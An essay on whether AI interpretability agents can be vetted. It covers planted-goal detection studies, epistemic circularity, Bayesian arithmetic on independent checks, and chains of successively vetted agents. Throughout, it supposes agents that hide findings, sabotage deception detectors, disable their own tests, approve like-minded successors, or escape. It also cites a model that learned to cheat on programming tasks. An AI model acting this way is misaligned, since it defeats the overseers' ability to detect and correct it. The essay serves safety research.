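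The method also works only for concepts that fit into a single token of the model's vocabulary, apart from some extensions. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't expect it to reveal all misaligned reasoning. A model can do well-practised things, such as writing grammatical sentences, without using these representations much, and it might not need them for deception either if it has practised that enough.

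### Do these results carry over to goals that nobody planted?

Most of the successes above involve goals that researchers added in a burst of extra training at the end, which may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by giving small models the same quirk in different ways. The quirks were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

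Some models learned a deliberately added quirk during one stage of their original training, along with much else. Others learned the quirk only from the outputs of another model that already had it. An investigator then tried to identify each quirk from an activation oracle's answers about unrelated prompts.

| How the model acquired its quirk | How often the investigator identified it |
|---|---|
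| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk built into an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Learning from another model's outputs, average | 16.3% |
| Learning from a model that had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

Two models can behave alike but differ greatly in how easily people can identify the cause of that behavior from their activations. The Jacobian lens showed similar trends. The best results generally depended on comparing a model with a copy that lacked the quirk. Developers of a real agent can compare it with earlier versions, but these differ from it in many ways, most of them unrelated to any hidden goal.

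These models had only about a billion parameters, and a liking for Italian food may not resemble a plan to deceive people. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to become harder to find the earlier in training they arise, which would make goals that develop gradually harder to detect. But they changed only one stage of training and didn't test this directly.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to notice than ordinary behaviour because they tend to add something unconnected to the prompt, such as a secret word. Ordinary behaviour usually comes from something in the prompt itself, such as the name "max", so nothing looks out of place. If this is right, a schemer's hidden goal might be easier to find than Gemma's coding mistake, because it too would be unconnected to the prompt. But the goal would have to be active while people were looking, and in a form that their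 tools could read.

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing a naturally acquired disposition when they examined another model. Its trainers first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it in realistic programming exercises. It learned to cheat and also became misaligned in broader ways that nobody had directly trained. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lists even when the model began an ordinary programming task with nothing to cheat on. However, many of these words already appeared after the training on documents, before any reward for cheating. The rewards strengthened the signal, but the documents may have made it much easier to read than it would be in a model that had discovered cheating for itself.

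Success on planted goals therefore shows that current tools can sometimes read a goal, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often they would find one that arose by accident. That detection rate affects how much a clean audit should reassure researchers. Suppose they start with a 2% chance that an agent has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such a goal 41.1% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1.2%. If it would find one only 10.8% of the time, the probability falls only to about 1.8%. Both detection rates come from harmless quirks in small models, and the true rate for a hidden goal in a frontier agent could be higher or lower.

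### How much confidence could internal evidence give?

Many people have hoped that interpretability would eventually do much better than this. They argue that a clever deceiver can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that this made interpretability the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against that view in 2025.

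Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have serious flaws, but he thinks people have judged interpretability by a more lenient standard. Networks store many features on top of one another, and even the best tools reproduce activations with errors. An auditor who finds no sign of deception therefore can't rule out that the tool missed it, even if the model didn't try to hide it. Nanda doubts that either internal or behavioural methods will offer something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from a superintelligence without a major breakthrough. He is less sure about the field's distant future, since research progress is hard to predict.

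He still wants developers to use interpretability, because its mistakes should be partly independent of the mistakes behavioural tests make. Suppose behavioural tests would miss a hidden goal half the time and an internal audit would miss it 60% of the time. If the misses are independent, both methods fail together 30% of the time, and clean results from both would lower a 2% probability of a hidden goal to about 0.6%. If the audit misses every hidden goal that the tests miss, the probability stays at about 1%, the same as after clean behavioural tests alone. The benefit is probably somewhere in between. Even a mediocre internal method can be worth having if it catches some of the agents that behavioural tests miss.

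Google DeepMind's team considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise. It therefore wants to gather evidence about particular acts, such as whether a model planted a security flaw on purpose, rather than try to prove that a model is aligned. Such evidence would help people decide what to do with an interpretability agent they had caught leaving something out. It would help much less in deciding whether to hand work off to the agent, because that requires grounds to believe the agent has no harmful goal at all.

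That need is the best argument for a more ambitious kind of interpretability that aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Barez and colleagues list this as a separate research orientation. If researchers could account for everything that influenced an agent's reports, they could rule out a hidden goal instead of merely failing to find one. This work may also produce methods that still apply to future AI systems built very differently from today's.

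Critics reply that a large model contains far too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Supporters can respond that a person needs only the details relevant to one question. But to be certain of the answer, that person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which means examining all the other details too. Even a reasonable approximation is difficult in real networks, because other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one, and some components work against the output that the rest are producing. A component can therefore look unimportant in an experiment and still matter in normal use.

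Ambitious interpretability may therefore be hardest to achieve where people would need it most. Nanda allows that this could change if a huge number of highly capable AI systems worked on interpretability for the equivalent of thousands of years. They might inspect every feature of a model in detail or find methods that no human has thought of, but people would first need some reason to believe their reports.

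## Is it circular to vet an interpreter by interpretability?

Needing interpretability to decide whether to believe an interpretability agent seems circular. People want the agent because their own methods are too weak to show a large model's goals. But the agent is also a large model, so they seem to need the strong methods they wanted from it before they can rely on it.

For this to be a true circle, three things have to hold:

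1. People can't learn enough about the agent's goals without strong interpretability.
2. They can't get strong interpretability without the agent.
3. They can't use anything the agent produces until they have learned enough about its goals.

Together these imply that nobody could ever start using the agent, however honest it was. Denying any one of them breaks the circle.

The claim that people can't use anything from an unvetted agent is the easiest to deny, because they can confirm many findings without knowing what kind of agent made them. For example, an agent might suggest a new way to train probes. Researchers can test it on models with planted goals, and if it finds more of those goals than existing methods do, they have a better tool whatever the agent's motives were.

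People's need for strong interpretability to learn enough about the agent's goals depends on how they plan to use the agent. Behavioural tests may be enough if people still check most of its work and limit what it can access, but are much less likely to be enough if they plan to hand the work over to the agent.

People may need much weaker interpretability methods to find out whether a research agent leaves out unwelcome results than to understand a superintelligence. The claim that only the agent can supply strong interpretability doesn't distinguish between these levels. People could develop the weaker methods themselves and use the agent to develop the stronger ones. Carlsmith similarly argues that building an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence.

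So vetting an interpreter by interpretability is circular only if nobody can check the agent's work, its behaviour reveals too little, and nobody else can read its internals. That could be true of a future agent far more capable than people, but it isn't true of the agents of 2026.

### Can a source vouch for itself?

Philosophers use the term "epistemic circularity" for relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to take a sample of people's perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. If someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, a second person can check by looking, but this also relies on sense perception. Alston says that getting someone else to look "hardly changes the logic of the situation". Taking photographs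 doesn't help either, because somebody has to look at them.

Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises that come from the source itself. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are probably all basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that people can't have non-circular reasons to think such sources are reliable.

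This differs from assuming the conclusion. An argument that finds 97% of the sampled beliefs true has premises about goldfinches and trees, none of which states that perception is reliable. The person making the argument takes perception's reliability for granted only in practice. Alston thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose someone who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to suspect a trick, is justified in believing it is there without first showing that perception is reliable. The premises are then justified, and they can support the conclusion.

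But Alston also explains that the argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person won't accept the premises. And anyone who insists on an argument for every premise will soon have to use the conclusion as a premise.

Alston's fairly tolerant view of circular arguments gives little support to an agent that certifies itself. The people vetting an agent are like his doubter, because they don't yet trust it. Interpretability also isn't basic in his sense, because researchers can compare its results with goals they planted in a model, or with what a model goes on to do. They rely on their eyes and their reasoning to make these comparisons, but they don't have to assume that interpretability works.

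His argument also counts against requiring people to vet every tool with another fully vetted tool before using it, because they could then never use any tool. A reasonable standard has to let them stop at something they have no particular reason to doubt, such as their ability to read a test result on a screen.

### The driver and the stranger

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows although she has no reason to think it reliable. David James Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013) tells the story day by day. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right. On the second day it reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and concludes that the gauge is right again. After ten days she believes the gauge has a perfect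 record and infers that it is reliable.

The gauge is reliable in Vogel's story, but Roxanne's procedure hardly seems to show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes two explanations of her mistake. One is that she carried out a "No Lose Investigation", which could never have counted against the gauge. A gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record. The other is that she got her beliefs about the tank from the readings and then used them as if they were separate evidence about the readings.

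It is hard to say which general rule she broke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the obvious rule, that nobody should believe a source without first having a reason to think it reliable, seems to lead to doubt about nearly everything, including perception. A more modest rule against investigations that can't fail is enough to rule out self-certification. Suppose an agent studies its own activations on ten tasks, reports each time that it found no sign of deception, and offers the reports as evidence that it is honest. If a dishonest agent would have written the same ten reports, they are no evidence of honesty.

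Barnett gives another example, even closer to a self-certifying agent. Raymond is visiting an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger whether he is a knight. The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him. But a knave would also say yes. If Raymond initially thought the three types equally likely, he should now think there is a 40% chance that the stranger is a knight, 40% that he is a knave and 20% that he is a fool. The answer is some evidence that the stranger isn't a fool, but it doesn't help Raymond tell whether he is a knight or a knave.

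Barnett argues that it is a mistake to trust a doubtful source about anything, and that there is nothing especially wrong with asking it about itself. If he is right, it is inconsistent to refuse to let an agent vouch for itself but accept its reports on other models without any other reason to trust it.

Some philosophers disagree, arguing that people can sometimes be justified in believing a stranger without evidence that he is reliable. This disagreement matters less for agents, because people have specific reasons to doubt them, such as the ways training can reward a convincing answer over a true one. In Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, by contrast, Roxanne has no justification for thinking her gauge unreliable.

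### What an independent check adds

Roxanne could test her fuel gauge at a petrol station. If the gauge reads "¼" and her tank holds 40 litres, the pump should deliver about 30 litres before the tank is full. If it delivers only 10, the gauge was wrong. This test doesn't prove that the pump is accurate, but the amount it delivers depends on how much fuel is in the tank, and the gauge can't affect that amount.

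Unlike a fuel gauge, an agent might interfere with its own test, so a check on an agent is independent only if the agent can't influence the result. When people combine several checks, those checks should also not all miss the same agents.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that an agent has a bad disposition, such as a tendency to hide unwelcome findings. They have a test that catches 80% of bad agents and raises a false alarm for 5% of good ones. If *p* is the chance that the agent is bad before the test, *c* the share of bad agents the test catches and *f* the share of good agents it wrongly flags, then

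P(bad, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

| Evidence | Calculation | Chance that the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|
| One clean result | 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855) | 2.3% |
| One clean result, if a bad agent would have disabled the test nine times in ten | 0.092 ÷ (0.092 + 0.855) | 9.7% |
| Clean results from this test and a second, independent one that catches 60% | 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.812) | 1.0% |
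| Clean results from this test and an exact repeat of it | 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855) | 2.3% |

The calculations assume that the second test has the same 5% false alarm rate and that a disabled test always gives a clean result. If a bad agent can disable the test nine times in ten, its chance of being caught is only 8%, because a working test catches it 80% of the time. A clean result is then almost worthless as evidence, although it looks the same to the researchers as one from a working test.

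A second test can also be partly independent of the first. Suppose it catches 60% of all bad agents but only 20% of those that the first test misses. Two clean results then leave a 1.9% chance that the agent is bad, so the second test has added very little. Its overall success rate doesn't show how much it adds, so researchers have to try it on the bad agents that the first test missed.

### Who does the vetting?

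An agent that vets itself is in Roxanne's position. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a bad agent always gives itself a clean report, while a good one wrongly accuses itself 5% of the time. A clean report then raises the chance that the agent is bad from 10% to 10.5%. Self-examination can still be useful when it produces an admission. An honest agent might find an unwanted tendency left over from training that it had no other way of noticing, and people could then test for it. People should follow up any fault the agent reports and give no weight to its assurance that it has none.

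A copy of the agent probably shares any hidden goal, which would give it a reason to help the agent pass, and it is likely to overlook the same things. A copy may be quite useful, however, against an agent that only chases scores. Such an agent has no larger goal for the copy to protect, so if people reward the copy for finding faults, it may expose the agent to raise its own score. But many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason not to count on this.

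An older or weaker system is a better choice, because people have had longer to study it and it may lack the skill to carry out a deception. Its faults may also differ from the newer agent's, though less so if the same company trained both on similar data. But it may not be able to understand the newer agent. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* suggests that a language model may be unable in principle to interpret another of similar ability fully, just as one person can't perfectly understand another's thoughts. The essay gives no evidence for this guess. Vetting also doesn't require a full interpretation, because the vetter only needs to answer a few questions, such as whether the agent recognised a test. The small model that ran the *AuditBench* investigations often identified what larger models were hiding, though those models weren't expert interpreters trying to outwit it.

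The fourth option is for people to vet the agent with tools they have validated on planted-goal models. This is the closest to Roxanne's trip to the petrol station. The people who planted the goals know the right answers, so they can measure how often a tool fails.

That measurement is somewhat uncertain even if everyone is honest. If a tool finds 16 of 20 planted goals, its true success rate on goals of that kind could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. In the invented example, a clean result would then leave a 0.7% to 4.9% chance that the agent is bad. Goals that nobody planted may also be harder to find. If the tool catches only 20% of those, a clean result leaves an 8.6% chance.

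The agent may also have helped build the tool. Suppose it wrote part of a deception detector and added a flaw that makes the detector ignore models like the agent. The detector could still find 80% of the goals planted in other models, so the validation results would look good. This is the case in the table where a clean result lowers the risk only to 9.7%. Testing the detector on more planted goals in other models wouldn't reveal the flaw.

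Researchers could plant goals in copies of the agent itself and check whether the detector finds them, although the extra training might remove the feature that triggers the flaw. It would be safer to vet each agent with tools that people finished before it existed, or with tools simple enough for people to read and rewrite. These tools may be cruder than the ones the agent could offer, but a test that catches 40% of bad agents and that the agent can't influence would lower the risk to 6.6%. That is less than the risk that remains with the sophisticated detector when a bad agent can usually disable it.

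### Trusting one system at a time

People may not have to vet the most capable agent on their own. They could vet a fairly weak agent first, use it to help vet a slightly stronger one, and continue from there. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* relies on such a chain when it proposes that research agents train their own successors. In that chain, no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself, and people only have to align the first.

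In the comments, the essay's author imagines superintelligences building Dyson spheres, huge structures that collect a star's energy, in 2035. People couldn't oversee this work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could. A still weaker system would have overseen that one, and so on back to a system that people trained directly. The author also argues that oversight would keep up, because as AI systems do more work that people can't evaluate, they put more work into evaluating it.

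A chain like this isn't circular, because each system is vetted by earlier ones and the first is vetted by people. One commenter objected that the essay's first step assumes people have already solved alignment. The author replied that people do have to align some system at the start, but it needn't be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but people must still align the first system and check that they have succeeded, and critics doubt that people could do that either.

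Errors accumulate even with a good start. Suppose that each new agent independently has a 10% chance of being bad, and that two independent tests reduce this to 1% for the agents that pass. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one bad agent gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. That is much lower than the 65% chance without vetting, but about the same as the risk from a single unvetted agent.

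A bad agent in the chain may also do more damage than it could on its own, because its next job is to vet its successor. Even if it couldn't take over the world itself, it could approve a more capable successor that shares its goals and leave the takeover to that system. People can make this harder by keeping their original tests and some older agents in use at every step, so that no agent is vetted only by its predecessor.

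Errors might also shrink from one generation to the next. The essay suggests that AI that follows instructions in some situations will build AI that follows them in more, which its author calls a "basin of instruction following". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first agent disregards its instructions in 5% of the situations that matter. After ten generations, the rate will be about 0.5% if it falls by a fifth each generation, and about 31% if it rises by a fifth. Much of the disagreement about step-by-step trust is therefore about whether errors tend to shrink or grow. The essay gives reasons for optimism but no measurement over several generations, and its author thinks it isn't obvious how hard it would be to get AI systems into the basin.

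Systems in a chain are also likely to share blind spots. If every generation learns from similar data and uses improved versions of the same tools, every later generation may miss a kind of deception that the first tools missed. Each new clean result adds as little evidence as the exact repeat in the table. Using agents from different developers would probably help, though developers read the same research and often train their models in similar ways.

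People also disagree about whether the steps would stay small. Some argue that AI progress is exponential, so each generation will be further ahead of the one that has to vet it. Others reply that this depends on how progress is measured. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but combined benchmark scores have risen roughly linearly. Neither scale tracks how well one generation can detect dishonesty in the next, which is what matters here. Researchers could measure this for existing models by having each generation look for goals planted in its successor.

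The hardest objection is that nobody can test in advance how an AI will behave when it first becomes able to escape human control. Critics of relying on AI to align later AI sometimes compare it with building the first steam-powered vehicle. Earlier steam engines were stationary pumps, so experience with them gave nobody a reason to think about brakes. Similarly, the first AI that could really escape would face a choice that no earlier one had faced. Even if it were only slightly more capable than its predecessor, it could behave very differently if that small difference turned a hopeless escape attempt into a promising one.

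The essay's point that agents should keep following instructions on familiar kinds of task is reassuring if an agent has learned a general habit of following them, but much less so if it has followed them so far because it expected to be caught if it didn't.

Suppose people can check physics problems at the two easiest levels of difficulty but not at the third. Carlsmith says they can train an AI on the easiest level and test it on the second, which gives them some evidence about how it would do on the third. He accepts that the method doesn't work on a schemer, which could behave well at both levels that people can check.

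### What the first trustworthy researcher requires

If trust has to begin with people, they must be able to build the first trustworthy research agent without advances that only such an agent could make. Otherwise, the vetting is circular again.

Carlsmith replies that they may not need such advances. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI able to do all kinds of alignment research, including the conceptual kind, mainly by doing much more of the experimental research they already do. People can judge experimental research by its results, so they can safely get more help with it from AI. He suggests that people might not have to do a lot of conceptual alignment research to build an AI that does it, just as they wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that does physics.

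The comparison shows that there is no logical circle, because building a researcher is a different task from doing its research. It helps less with the question of trust, because people could check an AI physicist's predictions by experiment and so use its work without knowing much about its goals. They would want a trustworthy alignment researcher largely for questions that no experiment can settle in time. Carlsmith recognises part of this difficulty. He says that arguing that such an AI is safe would itself be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. But he doubts that this would take so much new conceptual work that people would need a lot of AI help with it.

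He also considers what to do if the available agents might be schemers. People could still use them for experimental research that humans can check thoroughly, if they can also get the agents to do their best work and block other dangerous actions, such as escaping. He finds this prospect frightening and thinks the first response should be to look for another plan. If people do try it, he wants them to do so only temporarily, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in the next systems. For interpretability, this would mean using an untrusted agent to improve the tools for vetting its successors, which is safe only if people can find any flaws it hides in those tools.

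Carlsmith allows that building the first trustworthy researcher may require serious conceptual advances. If people needed a lot of AI help to make those advances, he says, the help couldn't come from the researcher they were still trying to build. It could come from weaker AI, but people would have to judge its conceptual arguments for themselves. Otherwise human researchers would have to do the work, and they would probably need a long pause in AI development to finish it.
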